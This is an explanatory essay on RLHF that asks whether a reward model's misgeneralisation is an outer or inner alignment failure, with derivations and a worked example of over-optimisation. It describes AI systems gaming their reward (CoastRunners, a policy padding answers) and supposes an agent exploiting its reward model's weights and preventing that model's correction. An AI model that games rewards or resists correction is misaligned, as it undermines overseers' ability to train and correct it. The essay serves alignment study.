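# Whether Inner and Outer Alignment Labels Depend on Where the System Boundary Is Drawn

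## How a reward model and a policy are trained, and what "outer" and "inner" mean

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. Training always optimizes some measurable objective, and researchers call it "outer misalignment" when that objective differs from what the designers want. "Inner misalignment" means that the objective is sound but the trained model pursues something else. The terms date from 2019, and people use them to sort failures and to divide up the work of preventing them.

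Developers train chat models partly using scores from a reward model, a second neural network that has learned from human judgements. The reward model can score an answer wrongly even if every judgement it learned from was right, and it is not obvious whether to label such an error an outer or an inner alignment failure. The label seems to depend on the system boundary, meaning the choice of which components count as the trained system and which count as the objective or environment given to it.

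### Training a reward model, then a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains both a reward model and a policy. Reinforcement learning lets a model act, scores its actions, and adjusts it to make high-scoring actions more likely. The model that learns to act is the policy, written π. For a chat model, an action is a whole answer y to a prompt x. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF gets its scores indirectly from people. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into three processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the policy against the reward model.

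OpenAI's InstructGPT is a useful example, and ChatGPT followed its recipe with small changes. The figures here come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The team began with GPT-3, a language model that had learned to continue internet text. Asked for the capital of France, such a model may well continue with a list of similar questions. To get a model that answers, the team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, using demonstration answers that hired labelers had written. Both the reward model and the policy start from this fine-tuned model.

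Next, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the dataset for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The InstructGPT team considered that quite high, and it probably is for such a broad task, but it also means that describing the human labels in a real dataset as "right" is an idealization.

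To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how preference relates to quality. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and that people prefer one answer to another with a probability that depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

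If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of two points 88%. The reward model, written r̂, is a network that has to guess these hidden scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard loss, which training makes as small as it can:

L(r̂) = −E[ log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) ) ]

Here y_w is the answer the labeler preferred, y_l is the other answer, and E is the average over all comparisons in the dataset. Each comparison adds a penalty that grows as the reward model assigns a lower probability to the labeler's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scores the preferred answer two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

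The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only in this way lead to the same optimal policy, so this ambiguity in the reward function is harmless.

More importantly, the loss contains only the answers that people compared, so the score r̂ gives to any other answer depends on how the network generalizes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also treats the "true" human scoring function as generally outside the set of functions the reward model can represent. If so, more labels will shrink the errors but not remove all of them.

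The reward model is built much like the policy. For InstructGPT, the team took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer, and trained it to output one number instead of text. They used reward models with 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

Now the policy. The InstructGPT team used another 31,000 prompts for this stage, and these came with no human labels at all. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) nudges the policy towards answers that score higher. No person has to judge these answers while this goes on. The thing to maximize is

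E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where the average runs over prompts from the dataset and answers from the policy. The reference model π_ref is normally the fine-tuned model from before, frozen. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the policy still behaves exactly like the reference model and grows as the two come apart. The number β, which the developers choose, sets the price of drifting.

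This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r̂(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. If we call this distribution π_opt, the objective for a given prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

So the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The smaller β is, the faster that factor grows. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% and answer B 10%, and the reward model scores B one point higher. The optimal policy then gives B 11% with β = 10, 23% with β = 1, about 45% with β = 0.5, and 99.96% with β = 0.1. These probabilities are the same whether B deserves the extra point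 or the reward model scored it wrongly. If B is in fact the worse answer, the optimal policy with a small β gives the worse answer almost every time.

The KL penalty is mainly there to keep the policy from straying too far from the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. Rafailov and colleagues give this reason and add that the penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The InstructGPT team added theirs to limit over-optimization, in which training optimizes the reward model's score so strongly that the true score falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that a larger β, the penalty's coefficient, keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves the optimizer less free to increase reward. Developers sometimes describe moving away from that starting point as spending a "KL budget".

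PPO training doesn't compute the exact solution, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. (Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to train a policy without a separate reward model.) Instead, PPO approaches the optimum by sampling answers and adjusting the policy, and it may stop short or reach an unexpected policy. A bad answer from the finished policy can come from a wrong score or from how the policy learned, and the two cases may look identical from the outside.

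Developers can also repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers and fitting a new reward model. InstructGPT's developers did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

RLHF is now one of several methods used to train a model after its initial training. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and a newer method that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Leading recipes now have many stages. Learned reward models are still used where answers can be judged only by someone's preference.

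### The definitions of 2019

Training is a search for a good model. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worried that this search might find a model that itself runs a search, with a slightly different objective.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Because the definition concerns how the system works internally, good results alone don't show that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but only the person who designed it did any searching. By this definition, an ordinary image classifier is more like the bottle cap than like the designer.

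The learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. It selects models according to the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected reward. If the model it finds is also an optimizer, they call that model a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for below, the counterpart of "meta"), and the objective it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify only the base objective; the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good performance in training. Hubinger and colleagues caution that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself running a certain kind of algorithm, rather than a smaller agent inside it.

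The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the intended objective, which is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The names refer to where each gap lies. Hubinger and colleagues call the inner problem "entirely internal to the machine learning system", while the outer one lies between that system and the people outside it. Naming the problems this way assumes that one knows where the system ends.

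In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and the doors in every training maze happen to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn exactly the same reward, so training does not distinguish between them. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, in which case it is robustly aligned with the base objective. Or it may navigate skilfully to the red objects, in which case it is pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective matched the base objective in the training mazes but differs from it elsewhere.

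Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a model's mesa-objective from its behavioral objective, which is the objective that a perfect inference from its behavior would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective; the bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap. A mesa-objective is one that the model's internal search uses, so a model without internal search has none. On the strict definition, such a model cannot be inner misaligned, however badly it behaves in new situations, because it has no mesa-objective that could differ from the base objective.

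### The looser usage

That condition is demanding, and much of the later writing drops it. In the looser usage, "outer" means that the reward was misspecified and "inner" means that the model's goal misgeneralized. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) defines both under the names "reward misspecification" and "goal misgeneralization".

A reward function is misspecified, they write, to the extent that the rewards it assigns fail to match its designer's actual preferences. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy that behaves well in training competently pursues an unintended high-level goal in a new situation. If the policy instead acts incompetently there, the failure is capability misgeneralization. Their example of goal misgeneralization is an environment that rewards opening boxes, each of which uses up one key. Training had more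 boxes than keys, so collecting keys was always worthwhile. When testing had more keys than boxes, the policy kept collecting keys it had no use for. Goal and capability misgeneralization are both forms of policy misgeneralization, in which a policy trained with correct rewards behaves badly in new situations.

Ngo and colleagues say a policy has goals if it internally represents possible outcomes and which actions would lead to them, and consistently picks actions that it predicts will bring about some favored set of outcomes. In an endnote they say that a stricter definition, requiring an internally represented value or reward function, would be closer to the 2019 concept of a mesa-optimizer. They keep the simpler definition because it is hard to say precisely what would qualify under the stricter one, which seems a fair reason. Their choice also means that people who say "inner misalignment"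 may have quite different tests in mind, and a failure can count as inner misalignment under one test but not the other.

### Two clean cases

Some failures are easy to classify. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the boat to race, but the agent found that it could earn more reward by driving in circles and picking up the same power-ups repeatedly, as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* also recounts. OpenAI presented this as a case of a misspecified reward function, and that description clearly fits. The agent learned to do what was rewarded during training, but the designers had rewarded the wrong behavior. The exploit is a useful illustration because it is simple by current standards. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists it among early examples and traces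 the progression from there to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes CoinRun, a platform game that researchers built to measure generalization. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, and only collecting the coin earns reward. This reward is correct if the goal is to get the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random accessible places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It could still dodge the obstacles, but it had learned to go right.

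A high rate of coin collection is poor evidence that an agent is pursuing coins. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Where an agent goes when the coin is off its path is better evidence.

The coin failure can be repaired by changing the training levels, without changing the rule for earning reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the researchers varied the coin's position in training. Letting it appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level at test time. More varied race tracks would not obviously have helped the boat, because the same pickups would still have earned reward.

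The two cases are easy to classify largely because the reward in both games is code, so one can work out what reward it would give in situations that never came up in training. A coin in the middle of a CoinRun level earns exactly the same reward as a coin at the end. An observer can therefore check the objective first and then the agent. Even so, CoinRun is a clear case of inner misalignment only in the looser usage. The agent's run to the right shows a misgeneralized goal but not an internal search, and under the 2019 definition one would have to find that search before calling the agent a mesa-optimizer.

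### Two trained models, one pair of labels

The definitions of outer and inner alignment were written for one objective and one trained model. CoastRunners and CoinRun fit this description because each has one hand-written reward and one trained agent, but RLHF trains two models in sequence. In the first stage, gradient descent trains the reward model r̂ by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss. In the second stage, training adjusts the policy to maximize r̂'s score minus the KL penalty. The same network is therefore the trained model in the first stage and most of the objective in the second. Hubinger and colleagues mention in passing that a base objective may itself be a learned model, but their scheme still includes only one objective and one model.

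Casper and colleagues sort problems with RLHF into those with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. This gives the reward model its own category, which the outer and inner distinction does not. Under reward misspecification, Ngo and colleagues discuss language models that exploit imperfections in their learned reward functions by writing text that scores very highly but that human raters dislike. They also imagine a policy that plans ahead and rates its plans with its own learned reward model. If that model is biased, they say, better planning could make goal misgeneralization worse. Both cases involve a flawed learned reward model, but the first model is outside the policy and trains it, while the second is part of the policy.

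Suppose the human comparisons were all correct and the reward model fits them, but it still gives a high score to a bad answer of a kind no labeler saw. The policy learns to write such answers. Is this a gap between the intended objective and the base objective, or between a base objective and what a trained model learned from it?

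## The same reward model error under three system boundaries

Alignment researchers have debated this question online through a thought experiment that rules out most other failures. The developers have a perfect reward signal, because a person who looks at an outcome always judges it correctly. But each judgement takes time and money, so the developers train a reward model on a sample of judgements and use it to score everything else. The agent's only goal is to get a high score from the reward model. The agent would be aligned if the reward model had learned the signal perfectly, but it has learned it almost perfectly, and all its errors are on outcomes unlike those in its training data.

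The assumption that judgements are expensive is realistic. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that policy optimization samples far too many responses for people to rate in real time. The assumption that judgements are perfect is unrealistic, but it rules out labeler error as the cause of any failure.

A few wrong scores would be a small problem for an agent that learned only by trial and error and rarely came across those outcomes. But a more capable agent could work out a plan to reach them without ever having tried it. It might get hold of the reward model's weights, use gradient descent to find states with extremely high scores, and then look for actions that lead there. Researchers have done something like this to image classifiers, adjusting a picture until the network's score for "dog" is as high as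 possible, and the result isn't a picture of a dog. There are so many strange inputs that some probably score higher than any real photograph.

Retraining the reward model as the agent changes works if people can see the exploit and survive its first appearance, but not if the first attempt does irreversible damage or the plan includes stopping the update. An agent guided by the current scores has reason to prevent the correction, because a corrected reward model would give the plan a lower score. Developers could also penalize any outcome unlike those seen before. But people want some new outcomes, and an agent under such a penalty might try to keep the world from changing. The penalty would replace an error in learning the objective with an error in the objective itself. Better reward models may also prove robust enough that none of this matters much.

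The original version of the thought experiment described the case as a failure with no misaligned inner optimizer. That is correct under the strict definition, because the agent pursues exactly the score that training rewarded. One respondent argued that an inner alignment failure had still occurred, in the training of the reward model. Alternatively, the respondent suggested, the policy and the reward model could be treated as a single AI system, and the inner failure would belong to that system. The respondent added that not everyone would agree, because people mean different things by inner and outer alignment.

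### Three places to draw the line

Suppose first that the system is the policy alone. The objective then includes everything that produces the policy's score, including the reward model and the KL penalty. This objective rewards some bad answers, though the designers want good ones. The policy does what the objective rewards, so the failure is outer misalignment, much like that of the boat in CoastRunners. An engineer who receives a finished reward model and has to train a policy on it would naturally see the failure this way.

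If the reward model is the system, its training objective is to predict human judgements. The judgements were right and the reward model fits them, but what it learned differs from human judgement on unfamiliar answers. This is inner misalignment in the looser usage, though whether a network that only outputs scores can be misaligned in any stricter sense is a separate question. The error resembles that of the CoinRun agent, which was trained on levels where reaching the coin and running right were indistinguishable. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* treats reward models as learned systems with their own failures, and warns that developers often overlook their shortcomings.

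Whether this error counts as "inner" depends on how one reads the reward model's objective. The Bradley–Terry loss covers only the answers that people compared, and on those the reward model may be as good as possible. The reward model falls short of its objective only if that objective is to predict people's preferences in general, including for answers they never saw. That reading is easy to adopt in the thought experiment, because the perfect signal exists for every outcome and developers could pay to consult it.

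*"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that if the optimizer succeeds, a failure to generalize from training to deployment is always an outer failure. Its example is evolution, with reproductive fitness as the objective. It classifies masturbation as an inner failure but birth control as an outer one, because contraceptives are new and our ancestors' environment could not have selected against using them. By this rule, the reward model's error is outer even when the reward model is the system. The rule in effect makes the choice of training data part of the objective, which is defensible but differs from the definitions used here. Moving the boundary changes the label predictably only if the definitions stay fixed.

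The remaining option puts both models inside the boundary. The system then takes in human judgements and produces a model that answers prompts. Its objective is to satisfy those judgements, which are sound, yet the model it produces writes answers that people would reject. This is again inner misalignment in the looser usage. The reward model's wrong score is now an error in an intermediate step of the system's computation.

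### Two training runs

"Outer" and "inner" can both be right because RLHF contains two training runs. The first produces the reward model, which then serves as what Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, call a "surrogate objective" for the policy. In the first run, the failure is inner because the reward model learns a flawed function despite a sound objective. The same error makes the objective of the second run unsound, and the policy follows that objective faithfully, so the failure there is outer. Similarly, a cracked axle is a manufacturing problem for the supplier and a materials problem for the car factory that buys it.

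A definition based on causes gives the same pair of answers. *Outer vs inner misalignment* calls a failure outer if its main cause is incorrect training rewards and inner if its main cause is inductive biases, the tendencies that determine how a network generalizes beyond its training data. The policy's bad answers are an outer failure because they come from incorrect rewards. The reward model's labels were correct, so its bad scores come from how it generalized and are an inner failure.

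The labels don't contradict each other as long as each is paired with the training run it describes. Disagreement starts when someone asks whether "the RLHF system" had an outer or an inner failure, because that phrase could mean only the policy or everything the developers trained.

There are also reasons to treat the reward model and the policy as one system. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences on its training distribution and its accuracy on the optimized policy's answers. Although the gap describes the reward model, measuring it requires knowing which policy writes the answers, so the same reward model could have a small gap with a cautious policy and a large one with an aggressive policy.

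The connection is even closer if developers alternate between the two runs. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) points out that the policy's current behavior then determines what the reward model will learn from next, and that ordinary iterative training ignores this influence when it updates the policy. The paper uses "alignment collapse" for cases where this short-sighted process systematically fails to reach the safe equilibrium of the two-model game. It proposes adding a penalty during policy training, even though much of the damage shows up in the reward model. This feedback makes it harder to treat the reward model as given to the policy from outside.

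### A worked example

A small example shows how one wrong score can do a lot of damage. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A is 100 words long and useless, B is 200 words long and good, and C is 300 words of useless padding. The true scores are 0 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C.

Before reinforcement learning, the reference model writes A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. C is so rare that there is an 83% chance that a sample of nine answers doesn't include it. Suppose the labelers compare only A with B. B's true score is two points higher than A's, so under the Bradley–Terry model they prefer B in 88% of comparisons. The reward model fits this rate exactly by giving A a score of 0 and B a score of 2.

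The labels do not determine the score for C. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives length as an example of a feature a reward model may use to predict preference, and here length predicts the labeled preferences perfectly. If the reward model has learned to add two points for every extra 100 words, it scores C at 4. It therefore predicts that people will prefer C to B 88% of the time, when they would actually prefer B 88% of the time. More comparisons of A and B would not help, because the reward model already predicts those correctly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues more generally that standard RLHF may fail to reach an optimal policy even with unlimited training data, because updating the policy moves it away from the data.

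Now train the policy. With these learned scores, the exact solution from the previous section gives these results:

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean learned score | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| β = 2 | 24.9% | 67.6% | 7.5% | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| β = 1 | 9.4% | 69.6% | 21.0% | 2.23 | 1.39 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% | 3.36 | 0.62 |
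| β = 0.25 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 3.98 | 0.02 |

As β decreases, the learned score keeps rising, but the true score rises and then falls. At first B gains probability, mostly from A, which is an improvement. Later, probability moves from B to C. The true score peaks at about 1.42 when β is about 1.25, where A and C are equally likely. When β is below about 0.63, the policy is worse than it was before training. If the reward model had scored C correctly, the policy with β = 0.5 would have had a mean true score of 1.96.

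This is a small example of over-optimization, and researchers have measured the same rise and fall in much larger models. Over-optimization can also occur without a systematic bias towards length. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) studies a similar choice among three options and shows that, for any fixed number of comparisons, there is a version of the problem in which the usual way of fitting a reward model leads to over-optimization with at least 9% probability.

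*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) analyzes a case even closer to the example. It also has a good option A, which the data cover well, and a bad option C, which the data barely cover. In this case labelers do see C, perhaps only once, and happen to mark it as preferred. This is quite likely under the Bradley–Terry model, where people choose the worse option about 27% of the time when the gap is one point. The paper proves that several methods for training directly on preferences can then lose more than 0.15 points, on a 0-to-1 scale, with a probability of at least about 10%. Penalties for moving away from the initial model do not reliably prevent this.

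Their version raises a further boundary question, which is whether the error was in the labels or in the learning. The only comparison that included C ranked it wrongly, but it was an ordinary sample from preferences that are correct on average. If "the human labels" means the comparisons that developers actually collected, the error was already in the labels. If it means the preferences that people would show over many comparisons, the labels were correct and the training relied too heavily on one comparison. The padding example avoids this ambiguity because its labels include no comparison with C.

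### Dividing up the loss

The loss in the example can be divided among the stages of training. Write u for the true score and r̂ for the learned score, and let J_u(π) be the mean true score of the answers that the policy π writes, with J_r̂(π) the mean learned score of the same answers. Let π* be the best policy according to u, which here always writes B. The regret of π is the true score it loses compared with π*. Adding and subtracting the learned scores gives

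J_u(π*) − J_u(π) = [ J_u(π*) − J_r̂(π*) ] + [ J_r̂(π*) − J_r̂(π) ] + [ J_r̂(π) − J_u(π) ]

The right-hand side adds up how much the reward model underrates the best policy, how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy on the learned score, and how much the reward model overrates the trained policy. For β = 0.5 these quantities are:

- underrating of the best policy: 2 − 2 = 0
- shortfall on the learned score: 2 − 3.36 = −1.36
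- overrating of the trained policy: 3.36 − 0.62 = 2.75

The total is 1.38 before rounding each part. The shortfall is negative because the trained policy gets a higher learned score than the best policy does, so if anything it has optimized that score too much. A positive shortfall would not necessarily mean that the policy was misaligned, because the KL penalty is meant to stop it from maximizing the score. With β = 2, for example, the exact solution has a shortfall of 0.35 even though it is optimal for the training objective.

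Adding 1 to every learned score would not change the policy, but it would change the underrating to −1 and the overrating to 3.75. Only their sum, 2.75, is meaningful. We call this sum the scoring error. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a related decomposition to bound regret over many rounds of training. It measures the reward model's errors on the difference in score between two answers, so a constant added to every score cancels out.

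To include the human labels, write h for the score that labelers' judgements imply, including the judgements they would make of answers they have not seen. The scoring error then divides into a labeling error and a reward model error:

labeling error = [ J_h(π) − J_u(π) ] − [ J_h(π*) − J_u(π*) ]

reward model error = [ J_r̂(π) − J_h(π) ] − [ J_r̂(π*) − J_h(π*) ]

These two terms and the shortfall sum to the regret, because everything involving h and r̂ cancels. The labelers in the example would have judged C correctly, so h equals u, the labeling error is zero, and the reward model error accounts for the whole 2.75.

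Moving the system boundary changes which of these amounts belong to the objective and which to the system:

| System | In the objective | In the system | Outside both | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | labeling error + reward model error = 2.75 | shortfall = −1.36 | none | 1.38 |
| Reward model alone | labeling error = 0 | reward model error = 2.75 | shortfall = −1.36 | 1.38 |
| Both models | labeling error = 0 | reward model error + shortfall = 1.38 | none | 1.38 |

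The policy writes the same answers and has the same regret in all three rows. The labels differ only because the boundary determines whether the reward model error counts as part of the objective or part of the system.

Not every failure changes its label like this. Suppose that people would have been fooled by the padding and scored C at 4. The policy would behave the same way, but the whole 2.75 would be labeling error, which is in the objective under all three boundaries, so everyone could call it an outer failure. Suppose instead that the reward model scores C correctly, and the policy writes C anyway because of something it learned in training. Then the loss is a shortfall, and it stays in the system whether the boundary contains the policy alone or both models. The ambiguity affects errors that arise between the labels and the policy.

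These amounts are not shares of the blame, because the loss is the size of the scoring error multiplied by how often the policy writes C. The reward model overrates C by 4 points at every β. The reference model writes C 2% of the time, so the loss is only 0.08 points. With β = 0.5, the policy writes C 68.6% of the time and the loss is 2.75 points. A better reward model would reduce the loss, and so would a policy that writes C less often. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* objects to the two-way labels because they poorly describe failures with several gaps or points of failure. This example has only one wrong score, but a single label still leaves out one of the two factors that determine the loss.

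Regret can also be divided in other ways. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) divides a policy's loss into concentration, optimization and generalization errors. Roughly, these come from a limited sample, from training that stops short of the best solution on that sample, and from the difference between performance on the sample and performance in general. This division would help someone decide whether to collect more prompts or train for longer. It is not much use for deciding whether to fix the labelers or the reward model, because it does not separate the two.

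*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* suggests settling such disputes by stating in advance how one wants to divide responsibilities between the reward function and the training process. In its example, an AI rewarded for correct answers kidnaps people and makes them ask it easy questions. One can say that the reward should have penalized kidnapping, or that the AI should have generalized sensibly from a reward that was adequate for answering questions. The same advice works for RLHF, but the developers also have to say whether training the reward model is part of writing the reward function or part of the training process.

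### Which part is "the reward"?

People have run into this problem in practice. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that even advanced systems will probably remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make them fail), and that this would cause many current alignment proposals to fail. Superhuman game-playing systems similar to AlphaZero turned out to be highly vulnerable. A policy that searches for high scores can act like an attacker on its own reward model, and discussion of the post turned to how RLHF might break.

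One commenter divided the failures by where they occur. Labelers may reward the wrong thing, for example because an answer fools them. The reward model may fail to predict the labelers' judgement. Reinforcement learning may also produce a dangerous policy that optimizes something other than the reward model. These failures correspond closely to the labeling error, the reward model error and the shortfall, and we can tell them apart without the words "outer" and "inner".

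The disagreement began with the phrase "reward hacking". Another commenter used it only for cases where the labelers reward the wrong thing. That commenter described a reward model that mispredicts the labelers as having poor sample efficiency, meaning that it needs too many labels to learn the right thing. The commenter who had proposed the division would not call the labelers' mistakes reward hacking. To that commenter, the reward model is the reward, because reinforcement learning receives its output, and people only supply its training data. The two agreed about what could go wrong but meant different things by "the reward".

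The formal definition of reward hacking can't be used to choose between them, because someone must first choose which reward function is the proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines reward hacking for a proxy and a true reward, as occurring when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. In the worked example, going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 raises the learned score from 2.23 to 3.36 and lowers the true score from 1.39 to 0.62. If r̂ is the proxy, this is a clear case of hacking. If the proxy is h, the labelers' judgement, there is no hacking, because h equals u and so the score under h also fell.

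Part of the disagreement was substantive, not just terminological. The commenter who mentioned sample efficiency thought that the reward model only has to be accurate about the answers the current policy writes, and that fresh human feedback can keep it accurate if it arrives often enough. The reply was that new feedback might not arrive quickly enough, particularly once developers want a model to do things that people cannot demonstrate. If the reward model needs a separate correction for almost every exploit, the number of labels required could grow exponentially. Who is right depends on how well reward models generalize from corrections, which could well change as models improve.

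The same discussion produced an idea for limiting the damage. Developers could train a policy on the current reward model, collect human judgements of its answers, and retrain the reward model. They would then return the policy to its earlier checkpoint and train it again, so that the policy they keep was never rewarded for the exploit. In the three-answer example, a trial policy with β = 0.5 writes C more than two-thirds of the time, so labelers would find it almost immediately. If they then compare C with A and B often enough for the reward model to learn C's true score of 0, the retrained policy writes B 98% of the time. Each round of corrections requires an extra training run.

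## Two arguments for a single label: the component's role and the error's origin

There are two arguments for giving reward model misgeneralization the same label wherever the system boundary is drawn. The first is that it is always outer misalignment because of the role the reward model plays in training, and the second is that it is always inner misalignment because of how the error originates.

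### The argument from role

The argument for "outer" goes like this:

1. The reward model supplies the objective that training uses to select the policy.
2. A difference between that objective and the intended one is outer misalignment.
3. When the reward model misgeneralizes, the objective it supplies differs from the intended one.

It follows that reward model misgeneralization is outer misalignment. The last premise is hard to dispute, so the disagreement is about the other two.

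In their 2019 definitions, Hubinger and colleagues already seem to count learned reward models as part of the objective. They write that practitioners control the base objective directly, either by specifying a loss function or by "training a model for it". They also discuss an earlier proposal to train agents on learned reward models, and equate its "reward model" with their base objective.

One could object that the designers never chose the reward model's scores. They chose the labelers, the comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss, and gradient descent produced the scores from these. In that respect, a reward model's high score for padded answers is more like a mesa-objective, which programmers never specify, than a loss function.

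The reply is that a base objective is defined by what training selects for, regardless of who produced it, and policy training selects mainly for a high score from the reward model. Developers can also test a finished reward model and reject it, which gives them more control over it than over an objective hidden inside a policy. This reply probably saves the premise, but it makes "outer" less informative. The word suggests that the designers asked for the wrong thing, but here they asked for the right thing and the reward model's training produced something else.

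Hubinger and colleagues don't treat every learned reward predictor as part of the base objective, though. They also consider a system that combines a model trained to predict the base objective with a powerful, hand-written optimization algorithm. They suggest this design could prevent some inner alignment problems, since it might let developers train the system's internal objective directly. They warn that the learned predictor would still be "underdetermined off-distribution", so the design does not guarantee alignment. A wrong prediction in that system is an inner problem, even though the network that made it could be identical to an RLHF reward model, because the predictor guides the finished system's choices, whereas an RLHF reward model trains a policy. That fits the role argument well, but it also means nobody can label the error by inspecting the reward model alone.

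The taxonomy of Casper and colleagues appears to support the role argument too. It lists misgeneralization once as a challenge with the reward model, which can become a poor proxy despite correct labels, and again as a challenge with the policy, which can perform poorly despite perfectly correct training rewards. Casper and colleagues reserve the policy category for problems that can arise even when the fitted reward accurately reflects human evaluations, so a bad answer that the policy learned from a wrong score doesn't belong there.

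However, their appendix explains both problems in almost the same words. Better sampling can and should reduce them, but no finite sample perfectly represents a distribution with infinite support, and deployment will always differ from training. The taxonomy therefore classifies failures by network, without implying that the two networks fail in different ways. Even this classification isn't perfectly strict, because Casper and colleagues list what looks like a reward model error among the policy's problems. In their example, the base model's confident answers tend to be correct, so the reward model learns that sounding confident is good and reinforces this in the policy.

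### Was the bad behavior rewarded?

A simple test that one alignment researcher proposed for reinforcement learning agents gives some support to the premise that an error in the objective is an outer failure. If the agent did the wrong thing in training and got rewarded, or did the right thing and got punished, the failure is outer. If it did the right thing for the wrong reasons and got rewarded, the failure is inner. In the three-answer example, the policy got its highest score for the padded answer C, so the failure is outer by this test.

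The test is useful because it helps developers choose a repair. If every reward in training was correct, switching to a different reward function that also depends only on the agent's behavior would make things worse, and developers would have to change something else, such as the training environment. In the padding example, developers do need to change the reward function.

The researcher had hand-written rewards in mind, such as a chess program's point for checkmate, where it is easy to see which line of code is the reward. In RLHF, one can also apply the test to the reward model's training. The reward model got a low loss because it predicted the comparisons of A and B correctly, but it did so for the wrong reason, which was that B was longer. That makes the failure inner. The test therefore supports "outer" only if we have already decided to apply it to the policy.

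### The argument from origin

The argument for "inner" is that the reward model's error arose in the same way as the CoinRun agent's failure. The labels were correct, the reward model fitted them, and it failed only on unfamiliar answers. If the CoinRun agent's failure is inner in the looser usage, then by this argument the reward model's error should be too.

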